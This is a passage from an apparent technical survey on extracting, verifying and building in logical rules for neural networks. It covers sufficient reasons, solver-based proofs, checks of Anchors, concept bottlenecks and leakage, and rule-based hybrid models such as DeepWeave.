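Language models are far larger than any of these networks, and researchers have so far extracted rules mainly from parts of them or from very small versions. Friedman and colleagues use rules to describe the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a long list. One feature might stand for Canadian cities and another for the word "speaks". The rules describe how the features that enter a head determine the features that leave it.

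Two scores, both calculated from the weights, decide whether a rule exists. For a feature q of the current word, a feature k of an earlier word and an output feature u, they are

attention score = (W_Q·d_q) · (W_K·d_k)

value score = (W_V·d_k) · u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions in the activations that represent the two input features, u also stands for the direction of the output feature, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices. A high attention score means the current word draws heavily on the earlier one, and a positive value score means the earlier word promotes the output feature. If both are high, the rule is "k ... q → u". In one first-layer head, the pair "If ... then" explained most of what activated one feature.

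If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the output feature. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so attention given to one word is taken from the others. If a promoting word and a suppressing word have equal attention scores and no other word matters, the promoting word gets half the attention. With four copies of the suppressing word, it gets a fifth. Friedman and colleagues tested this on first-layer features by adding one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of real passages. The feature's activation fell further with each copy.

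These suppressing rules are the best argument in this work for examining a network's internals. One feature appeared to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppressed it. People usually interpret a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly, and such passages are unlikely to contain the words that suppress it. Researchers can find those words in the weights. In a rough test that considered only each feature's strongest pair of inputs, more than a quarter of first-layer features had at least one such suppressor.

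The output of some attention heads also depends on how many times a word appears. For example, another first-layer feature became more active when the word "games" appeared several times. A rule about one pair of words cannot express this.

Friedman and colleagues mainly tested whether the promoting rules could predict that a feature was active. For each feature, they took the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages that did not activate it, then used half of the passages to select rules and the other half to test them. This is easier than predicting the feature in ordinary text, because it leaves out weak activations and makes active cases as common as inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active at one word in 1,000, and a rule detects 95% of these cases but also applies wrongly to 5% of the others. In a balanced test, 95% of its detections would be correct, but in ordinary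 text only about 2% would be.

Much of the model remains outside these rules:

- They leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each word's features between the attention layers.
- They treat each word as if only one of its features mattered, although attention depends on many pairs of features at once.
- The output features have no symbolic definition of their own, so someone still has to work out what they stand for.
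- In later layers, the input features no longer correspond to single words, and the rules need more terms.

Hayes and colleagues tested their Python programs more strictly, by running the models with the programs in place of some attention heads. Huang and colleagues recovered programs for entire transformers, but only small ones.

A rule can describe one component correctly and still mislead someone about the whole model, as "at least two of three" does in the lender's deeper network. In GPT-2 small, any of the other 143 attention heads or the feed-forward layers could cancel or reverse the effect of the head that a rule describes.

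## Sufficient reasons and rules proved to hold

A proof can show that a rule has no exceptions, whereas testing it on a sample of applicants can show only that exceptions are rare. For a single decision, such a proof establishes a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the model's output whatever the other facts are.

Let f be the network, x an input and S a set of its features. S is sufficient for the output f(x) if

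f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on all the features in S

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. Researchers also call such a set an abductive explanation or a prime implicant.

The loan unit, which approves an applicant when 2A + 2B + C is at least 3, has these minimal reasons:

| Applicant meets | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
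| A, B and C | approve | A and B; A and C; B and C |
| A and B | approve | A and B |
| C | refuse | A and B are both absent |

In the last row, the sum cannot exceed 1 when A and B are both absent. The absence of only one isn't enough, because an applicant with the other and C reaches 3.

When the other features can take any value, each sufficient reason is also a rule that holds for every applicant. If meeting conditions A and B is sufficient for one applicant's approval, the unit approves every applicant who meets them.

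### Several correct reasons for one decision

The applicant who meets all three conditions has three different reasons. All are correct and they don't conflict, because each lists facts that are enough for approval without implying that those facts are necessary. No fact appears in all three reasons, so this applicant could fail any one condition and still get the loan. The applicant who meets only A and B has a single reason and would not get the loan if either condition failed.

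A single true reason can therefore mislead. If the lender tells the first applicant only about income and the clean record, the applicant may conclude that two years in the job did not matter. Listing every reason would prevent this, but the list can be very long. Under a rule that requires at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons.

Choosing the shortest reason doesn't always leave a single reason either, since the three here are equally long. A minimal reason also isn't always the shortest. Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the first condition is a minimal reason by itself, and so are the other two together.

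To reverse a decision, a change must alter at least one fact in every sufficient reason, because a reason that stays intact keeps the output the same. The applicant with A, B and C must lose two facts before the unit refuses. The applicant with only C must gain A or B, and in this case either is enough.

### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find sufficient reasons with a solver. A solver is a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The basic algorithm is short:

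1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Release one feature. Ask the solver whether any input that agrees with the features still fixed gets a different output.
3. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature.

For the applicant with A, B and C, releasing A first is safe because B and C add up to 3. Releasing B as well would leave only C, and releasing C instead would leave only B, so both must stay fixed. The resulting reason is "B and C". Starting with C would have given "A and B", so the order in which the features are tried determines which reason the applicant receives.

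The algorithm has to check each feature only once, because a feature that is necessary to the reason when more of the others are fixed remains necessary after some of them are freed. But the algorithm needs the whole model expressed as constraints, so an outsider who can only query the model cannot use it.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a surprising example from a model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has a score that depends on one feature, and the model picks the class with the highest score. For a bear, "gives milk" is sufficient by itself for the mammal prediction, because it sets the mammal score at 0.36 and no other class can score more than 0.29.

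The sufficient reason for classifying a pit viper as a reptile has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. Venom is not among them, although it is the only feature that affects the reptile score. The six conditions keep the other six scores so low that "reptile" scores highest even for a harmless snake. A sufficient reason can consist entirely of facts that rule out the alternatives, which may not be what a person expects from an explanation.

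### Why the question is hard for networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for different models with yes-or-no inputs. A question can be answered in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Single unit | Decision tree | ReLU network |
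|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k facts? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can at most k changes reverse the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

For a single unit, a program can rank the facts by their contribution to the decision and test the top k. In the loan unit, A, B and C contribute 2, 2 and 1. The top fact alone falls short of the threshold of 3, but the top two total 4, so the smallest reason for the applicant with all three facts has two.

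Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a network's output is hard for the same reason as checking an extracted rule. A program must rule out every counterexample. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because even after guessing the right set, the program must prove that it is sufficient. This problem's complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, is believed to lie above NP.

The path through a decision tree is a sufficient set, but it may include facts that don't matter. This result is less expected, since people usually regard trees as readable. The loan tree tests A, then B, and tests C only if the first two differ. B and C are enough for approval, but an applicant who has both and lacks A follows the path "not A, B, C", which makes the low income look like part of the reason.

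### How far solvers have scaled

For large networks, researchers usually settle for a weaker guarantee. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) let the features outside the reason vary only within a small distance of their actual values. The proof therefore covers only inputs close to the original. For a model that takes income in pounds, it might guarantee approval if the applicant's income changed by up to £500, but not cover someone who earns £10,000 less. If no change within the allowed distance affects the output, the reason contains no features.

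A verifier, a solver specialised for networks, can test such a guarantee by working with ranges instead of single numbers. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a small network given the input values 0, 1 and 1 scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether the second and third values are sufficient, the verifier lets the first range from 0 to 1. A hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 then outputs between 3 and 5. Carrying the ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the first value is.

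These ranges are cautious and tend to widen from layer to layer. In a deep network they may overlap even when the output never changes, so an overlap doesn't settle whether the output can change. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, therefore uses tighter linear bounds and splits undecided problems into smaller cases (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), such verifiers handle models with millions of parameters. The problem is still NP-hard in general, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports rapid progress on cases that arise in practice.

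Each of those successes involves one question about a network, but finding a sufficient reason for an image with 1,000 pixels may take 1,000 questions. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each question takes by merging similar units into a much smaller network whose output ranges enclose the original outputs. A set of pixels that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the set is too large to be useful, the algorithm shrinks it by gradually restoring the merged units.

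*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions by releasing many pixels together. This is unsafe if the verifier has checked the pixels only one by one. For the applicant with A, B and C, releasing either A or B alone is safe, but releasing both is not. FAME calculates how far each pixel could move the scores towards another class, and releases a group only if its combined effect cannot change the predicted class. It then recalculates the bounds and tries to release more pixels.

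The table compares VeriX+, the leading earlier method, with a combination of FAME and VeriX+, using averages per image. Free pixels could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for road signs.

| Network | VeriX+: features kept | Time | FAME with VeriX+: features kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 224 | 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 114 | 33.8 s |
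| Road signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 9.3 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 138.1 s |

The combination was faster on all four networks, though only slightly on the first, and it gave shorter reasons on three. All four networks are tiny by current standards. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each.

The largest network in the study, a ResNet for small colour photographs, has about 100,000 weights in its biggest layer. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU and released an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, although each could change by only 2 of 255 brightness levels. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241 for the full procedure with its final checks, and don't clearly explain the difference. In either case, the reason is proved to hold for the network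 but contains more than 500 pixels, too many for anyone to read as a rule.

### Testing Anchors against exact methods

Exact methods work much better on tables with a few columns, where they can also check the rules from faster methods. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for Anchors, which looks for rules that hold for at least 95% of sampled inputs. They trained models made of 50 small decision trees per class on five data sets and used Anchors to generate a rule for every distinct record. A solver then searched all possible combinations of feature values for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different output. If it found one, it repaired the rule, keeping as many of the original conditions as it easily could.

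| Data set | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions after checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income (Adult) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five data sets, most anchors had at least one exception. Removing the exceptions made the rules longer, especially for German credit, where the average rose from about two conditions to nine of the 21 features. A short anchor may therefore be readable only because it leaves out conditions that the model depends on. The checks took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per rule on average, and the repairs took at most 8 seconds on average.

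This is a harsh test, because a rule fails if it has a single exception among millions of combinations, and Anchors doesn't guarantee rules without exceptions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues instead measured how often the rules fail in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because these can be written exactly as logical formulas for a solver. The networks were small, with about 25 units per layer. For 300 inputs from each of three data sets, they estimated what share of all inputs matching the anchor get the output it states. Exact counting was impractical, so they used an approximate counter with a small error in practice.

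Anchors estimated its average precision at about 99%. The precision that Narodytska and colleagues found by counting was lower by an average of 34 percentage points for income, 25 for reoffending and 13 for loan repayment. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of their remaining features with the original record, the gaps fell to 20, 21 and 8 points.

### Applicants who could not exist

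A defender of Anchors can reply that many of these inputs never occur. The full space of combinations includes people recorded as both husbands and never married, and an exception of this kind harms nobody. The definition of precision in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, supports this reply because it uses a distribution that the user chooses. Anchors normally draws values from real records, whereas Narodytska and colleagues gave every combination equal weight, so the two precision figures measure different things. The developers of Anchors had found average precision of 93% to 97% on unseen real records.

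The reply is strong for averages but does not cover every exception. The anchor for the pit viper had four conditions, including no hair, no milk and no fins. A toad recorded in the data set also satisfies all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

A better solution is to give the solver a formula for the valid inputs, as Narodytska and colleagues do. A lender could then rule out inputs in which years in the job exceed age. The formula can also shorten the reasons. Suppose everyone with two years in the job has an income above the threshold, so C never occurs without A. "Two years in the job" is then a sufficient reason for approval, because it guarantees a sum of 3. But this shorter reason omits income, which contributes two of the three points, and it fails if the lender later accepts part-time workers on low pay. A reason proved for the full space would still hold after that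 change. Restricting the inputs this way is hardly feasible for photographs, because nobody knows how to write a formula that separates possible images from impossible ones.

### Proving rules about the whole model

An auditor usually has a set of rules instead of one decision to explain. Wurm separates three questions about such a set:

- Does each rule hold for the network?
- Are the rules consistent, so that some network could obey all of them?
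- Are they exhaustive, so that they never leave a choice between two outputs?

The loan example shows that the answers are independent. The three rules "approve if A and B", "approve if A and C" and "approve if B and C" hold and are consistent, but they are not exhaustive because they don't cover refusals. The surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" is consistent and exhaustive, but it doesn't hold for the unit. Checking that rules are consistent and exhaustive therefore provides no evidence that they hold for the network.

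One half of Wurm's proof that the first question is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks shows that a counterexample is easy to confirm. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Given a list of which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly test whether they have a solution that breaks the rule.

The other half turns a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a rule. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three conditions. Wurm builds a network with one input per variable and one unit per clause. A clause's unit can reach 1 only if at least one of its conditions is at least partly true, and otherwise outputs 0. With q clauses, the last unit computes

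output = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_q − (q − 1))

where c₁ to c_q are the outputs of the clause units. This equals 1 only if every clause unit is at 1. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the clauses cannot all be satisfied. A program that could quickly check any rule on any network could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

Until recently, this was also a reason to expect exponential running times in the worst case. That inference relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Wurm's theorem and the results of Barceló and colleagues still stand, but nobody can now infer an exponential worst case from them. They still imply that a polynomial-time method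 for every network would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Subexponential running times can also be far too long for a large network.

Wurm shows that deciding consistency and exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard for ordinary if-then rules and "m of n" rules. Monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never lowers the score", are an easy exception. A network that always gives the same output satisfies all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

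Wurm also proves that if a ReLU network's output is a number that varies with the input, no finite set of if-then or "m of n" rules can be consistent, exhaustive and true of the network. Such rules only restrict the output to certain ranges, and there is always a region where a slightly different network would stay within the same ranges. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan unit, which has eight possible inputs and two outputs. But if a lender's network calculates a continuous credit score, rules of this kind can't specify that score completely.

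### Building global rules from sufficient reasons

Proofs about single decisions can also serve as raw material for a description of the whole model. AXSGC, the method from August 2026 in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, does this for networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another:

1. For each paper, find a minimal set of words, in the paper itself or in papers up to two links away, that guarantees the predicted topic.
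2. Replace the names of the linked papers with their distance, which gives conditions such as "this word appears in the reason, one link away".
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these conditions, and turn each path into a rule.

The 77 rules for Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, had a fidelity of 90.7%, and the 31 rules for PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, reached 99.9%. The ten most widely applicable rules covered about 80% of the papers in Cora and 99% in PubMed.

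The model combines the words of linked papers in fixed proportions and adds up their weights, with no nonlinear layers, so it resembles the loan unit more than a deep network. AXSGC can therefore find the worst case one word at a time, without a solver. It deletes each word outside the reason that supports the predicted topic and keeps each one that supports another. The guarantee covers only deletions, so adding a new word could still change the output. The reasons are often long, with a median of 32 word occurrences on Cora and 292 on PubMed.

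The global rules have no guarantee, because the decision tree is an ordinary surrogate fitted to examples. Their fidelity figures are also hard to interpret. A condition tests whether a word belongs to the paper's sufficient reason, which AXSGC can compute only after the network has predicted the topic. The tree's inputs therefore already depend on the answer it is supposed to predict, which probably raises its fidelity. It also means that nobody could apply the 77 rules to a new paper without running the network first.

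## Rules over named concepts and rules built into the network

A rule needs conditions that people recognise, and pixels and single words rarely provide them. A person would identify a blackbird by its black wings and the shape of its bill, not by whether pixel 40,112 is dark. Some networks therefore predict named concepts such as "black wings" first and derive the answer from them. Others have the rules built in, so nobody has to extract them afterwards.

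### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues split a model into two parts:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The neural network g scores each concept for the input x, and f predicts the label from those scores alone. For an X-ray, one concept might be "bone spurs" and the label might be the severity of arthritis. Koh and colleagues trained g and f in three ways: separately, with f learning from the true concept values; in sequence, with f learning from g's scores; and jointly. Overall, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

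Whether a rule over the concepts describes the model exactly depends on whether the model passes on soft scores, such as 0.6, or hard scores, which are only 0 or 1. Suppose a network scores a loan applicant's documents on three conditions, A, B and C, and grants the loan if 2A + 2B + C is at least 3. The scores are A = 0.6, B = 0.6 and C = 0.4. A hard model rounds these to 1, 1 and 0, so the total is 4 and the applicant gets the loan. A soft model computes 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.8 and refuses the loan. The rule "at least two of the three conditions" is therefore exact for the hard model but not for the soft one.

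Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared both kinds with a new model on photographs.

| Data set | Concepts | Concept accuracy, hard model | Label accuracy, soft | Label accuracy, hard | Label accuracy, Park's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 112 | 95.2% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 143 | 85.4% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 892 | 84.4% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

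Hard concepts lower accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The low figures for the two CIFAR datasets are mostly due to a very small image network. With a large pretrained network, the model with hard concepts reached 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on CIFAR-100.

A model with a concept accuracy of 95% still gets about five concepts wrong per bird. If the errors were independent, a rule with ten conditions would have all of them right for only about 60% of photographs.

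A person who notices a wrong concept can correct it, and the model then recalculates the label. Park's model also revises related concepts, since a bird with a black crown, for example, usually has a black throat. After five corrections, each to the concept predicted with the least confidence, accuracy on birds rose to 76.8% for the hard model and 96.9% for Park's model. Most of the errors in Park's model therefore come from identifying concepts in the photograph, not from predicting the species from those concepts.

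### From concepts to a formula

Named concepts don't produce a rule by themselves. Park's model adds up weighted concepts, and its strongest evidence that one bird is a rose-breasted grosbeak is that the belly and breast are not solid in pattern. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes networks that take concept scores as inputs and provide a logical formula with their predictions. An example from *PyTorch, Explain!* (2021), which presents software for building them, is

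(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human

The version in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) builds such a formula in three steps:

1. Round each concept score to true or false.
2. For each example that the network assigns to the class, join the true concepts and the negations of the false ones with "and".
3. Rank the results by how many examples support them, and join them with "or" as long as this makes the formula more accurate on separate data.

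For the loan rule, step 2 gives four formulas, one for each kind of approved applicant: A∧B∧C, A∧B∧¬C, A∧¬B∧C and ¬A∧B∧C. A standard simplification algorithm reduces them to (A∧B) ∨ (A∧C) ∨ (B∧C).

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) states the formal requirement that the formula be true exactly when the network predicts the class. Two steps can break this equivalence. Rounding hides the difference between 0.6 and 1, as in the loan example with soft scores. Step 3 may also leave out a rare combination, so if few applicants meet B and C without A, the final formula could be false for them although the network approves them.

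### NeSyFOLD: rules over an image network's filters

Concept bottlenecks usually need someone to label the concepts in the training data. NeSyFOLD avoids this by starting from an ordinary image network that someone has already trained. Such networks contain filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method:

1. Run the training images through the network and record how each filter in the last convolutional layer responds.
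2. Turn the responses into a table of ones and zeros.
3. Give the table to a rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, which returns a logic program made of default rules and exceptions.
4. Use a labelling algorithm to name the filters.

A rule might read "bedroom if the bed filter is active, unless the bathtub filter is active". Training the network with a method called Elite BackProp often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller without lowering accuracy or fidelity.

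The names are probably the weakest part of these rules, because people assign them after the network has learned its filters. *ERIC* (2020) presents a similar method that reduced the 512 filters in one layer to 33 in the best case. The researchers named each filter by looking at ten images selected for it. Some filters clearly picked out subtypes within a class, which the training labels did not distinguish. Others responded mostly to forests, with no clear difference between them. A rule that uses one of these forest filters could have high fidelity, but a reader couldn't learn from the word "forest" what makes the filter respond. Adding rules for earlier layers doesn't solve this, because the set of rules grows exponentially with the number of layers.

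### Concept leakage

Even a concept named before training can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. A model had to separate odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

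The concept network was trained before the label predictor and without the odd-or-even labels, so those labels could not have caused the leak. The soft scores caused it, because a score depends on how far an image is from counting as a 4, which varies with the shape of the digit. Both scores closely followed the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

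Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues uses a rule of the same form as the loan rule. The label is 1 if at least two of three independent conditions hold, but the model has concepts for only two of them. In the lender's terms, it has scores for income and a clean record but none for time in the job. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of the two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when exactly one of those two conditions holds, the label depends on the third. The model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the missing condition with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

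Suppose an auditor extracts the rule "approve if the income score and the record score add up to more than 1.1" from such a model. The rule could match the model's decision on every applicant. But its wording would attribute those decisions only to income and a clean record, when they also depended on time in the job. A fidelity test would not reveal this error.

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked which parts of the input the concepts depended on and found that the concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

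Hard concepts reduce leakage but may not end it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept and training the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed to end leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues see some use for leakage as a diagnostic, because a model that does much better with soft concepts than with hard ones may have the wrong list of concepts.

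Leakage is difficult to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c its true value and y the label. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is the uncertainty about the label. In the digit experiment, the true concepts reveal nothing, so everything the scores reveal counts as leakage. But the formula compares totals. A poorly predicted concept could lose relevant information, gain an equal amount of leaked information and get a score of zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures what the soft scores add once the hard values are known, I(y; ĉ | c), which avoids this cancellation.

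A more practical test is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values, which should improve accuracy if the label predictor uses the concepts as named. Park tried this on a "label-free" model, which learns its concepts using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, instead of human labels. After 50 corrections per image on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the hard model's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. Leakage is a plausible cause of the drop, but there are others. The label-free model uses continuous scores, so someone has to choose a number to stand for "yes". The supposedly true values also came from CLIP, which can be wrong about individual images.

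### Adding a rule during training

Knowledge injection trains a network to follow given rules, usually by adding a penalty for violations, weighted by λ, to the prediction error:

L(θ) + λ·L_sym(θ; C)

Suppose the rule is "approve anyone who meets all three conditions", but the lender's records show that only 20% of such applicants got a loan. Let p be the approval score that the network gives this group. With squared errors and a constant left out, training minimises

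(p − 0.2)² + λ(1 − p)²

The minimum is at p = (0.2 + λ)/(1 + λ), so the remaining violation, 1 − p, is 0.8/(1 + λ). It is 0.8 without the penalty, 0.4 when λ is 1 and 0.08 when λ is 9, and it stays above zero for any finite λ.

If the lender approves every score of 0.5 or more, λ = 1 is already enough for the group as a whole. But a real network gives different applicants different scores, and the penalty applies only to training cases. The network could still refuse a new applicant who meets all three conditions.

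A hard constraint excludes this. The lender could define the output as

max(f(x), A·B·C)

where f(x) is the network's score, between 0 and 1. When all three conditions hold, the product is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the network computes. This covers every possible applicant.

If the network is guaranteed to follow a rule and the rule is wrong, no amount of data can correct the error. A soft penalty lets the network depart from the rule when the data contradict it, although Stan and colleagues warn that a large λ can still lower accuracy when the rules are wrong or incomplete. If another network reads A, B and C from documents, the guarantee covers the applicants whom that network classifies as meeting the conditions, who may not be the ones who actually meet them.

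Injection also explains little by itself. The rule fixes the decision for one of the eight kinds of applicant and leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible policies for the other seven. The lender can truthfully tell a refused applicant that the model follows the rule, but this gives no reason for the refusal.

### Networks that are formulas

A stricter approach makes the whole network a formula. Leandro uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1:

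- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

Each unit in Leandro's networks adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. A unit with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 therefore computes "and", and with a constant of 0 it computes "or". A weight of −1, with a suitable constant, negates an input. When all values are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. A weight of 0 removes an input. Training pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, which Leandro calls crystallization. If every weight reaches one of these values and the constants fit, people can read the network as a formula, with a fidelity of 100% by construction.

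A unit with whole-number weights may still be neither an "and" nor an "or". With weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a constant of −1, a unit follows the loan rule exactly, giving 1 if at least two conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With the same weights, a three-input "and" needs a constant of −2 and a three-input "or" needs 0. When a unit is neither, Leandro's method splits it into two-input units and keeps the closest formula it finds. For the loan unit, one of the closest is "(A and B) or C". This formula matches the unit for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, but it approves an applicant whose only qualification is two years in the job, and the unit refuses them. Leandro measures closeness as e to the power of minus the average error, which is e^(−1/8), or about 0.88, for this formula. A larger network could represent the loan rule exactly, with an "and" unit for each pair of conditions and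 "or" units to combine them.

Leandro compared three training methods, running each ten times on six small data sets. The table shows the method that produced the one exact formula.

| Data set | Runs that crystallized | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MONK-3 | 10 of 10 | 71.4% |
| Heart disease | 9 of 10 | 57.0% |
| MONK-1 | 7 of 10 | 56.5% |
| MONK-2 | 7 of 10 | 63.1% |
| Mushrooms | 6 of 10 | 66.8% |
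| Breast cancer | 0 of 10 | 63.2%, before rounding the weights |

The other two methods crystallized in every run because they force the weights to whole numbers, but their units generally needed the approximate rewriting.

The exact formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", came from an artificial puzzle called MONK-3 and classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly. The network receives every possible shape and colour as a separate yes-or-no input, so each term must stand for one particular value. The published formula omits these values, so readers can't tell what its terms mean, even though its fidelity is perfect.

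The accuracies are poor. On heart disease, always answering "healthy" would have scored about 60%, which is better than this method's average. Leandro also presents a heart disease formula with 85% accuracy from one run of another method, but the results table lists 60% for all ten runs of that method, so the 85% needs confirmation.

Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made crystallization much more reliable. On the heart disease data, no run crystallized without them. Leandro also proves that the unit where a shortcut rejoins the network computes an "and" or an "or" once its constant settles at −1 or 0, whatever the weights of the bypassed layer. These units are then readable, but one input to an "and" may still be a number for which nobody has a formula.

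### DeepWeave: rules and a network together

Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEAVE*, keep the neural network and combine it with rules to detect attacks on computer networks. Their system, DeepWeave, builds the rules automatically. It finds features that differ between attacks and normal traffic, sets thresholds from the normal traffic, joins a few conditions with "and" and tests the result on separate data. Very precise rules become "sufficient" rules and weaker ones "helpers". In the version called Guarded, the evidence for an attack is

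N ∧ (S ∨ H)

where N is the neural network's prediction, S a sufficient rule and H a helper. All three are probabilities rather than plain yes-or-no values.

A SYN flood is an attack that opens many connections and never completes them. An explanation of a SYN flood alert lists a very high rate of connection requests (probability 0.94) and repeated incomplete connections (0.88). These conditions are part of the calculation that raised the alert. Saad and colleagues compared such explanations with those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two methods that score features.

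| Measure | DeepWeave | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of an explanation | 2.4 conditions | 27.9 features | 15.7 features |
| Probability of the original prediction after removing the top item | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The same after removing the top ten | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Same top rule or feature across five training runs | 96.4% | 24.3% | 18.8% |

The differences are large, but the comparison favours DeepWeave in several ways. SHAP and Integrated Gradients explained a separate neural classifier, which may depend on many features. Explanation size is the number of conditions in one rule for DeepWeave, but the number of features that make up 90% of the total score for the other two methods. In the Guarded version, an attack prediction needs a rule whose conditions all hold, so removing one condition is bound to lower the probability. The rules keep the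 same structure when the system is retrained, which probably explains much of the stability. The table therefore shows that DeepWeave is easier to explain than the neural classifier, but not that rules would explain that classifier better than scores do.

The rules also improved detection. Saad and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a system misses attacks or raises false alarms. On records of whole connections, with 50 examples of each attack, the Guarded version scored 0.849 and the neural network alone scored 0.595. With 5,000 examples, the scores were 0.921 and 0.789. However, DeepWeave had more information than the network alone because its rules came from a larger pool of past traffic.

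No rule explains the neural prediction N. If N is low, DeepWeave can miss an attack even though a rule's conditions hold. Another version, Deferred, does not use the rules when the network is confident.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

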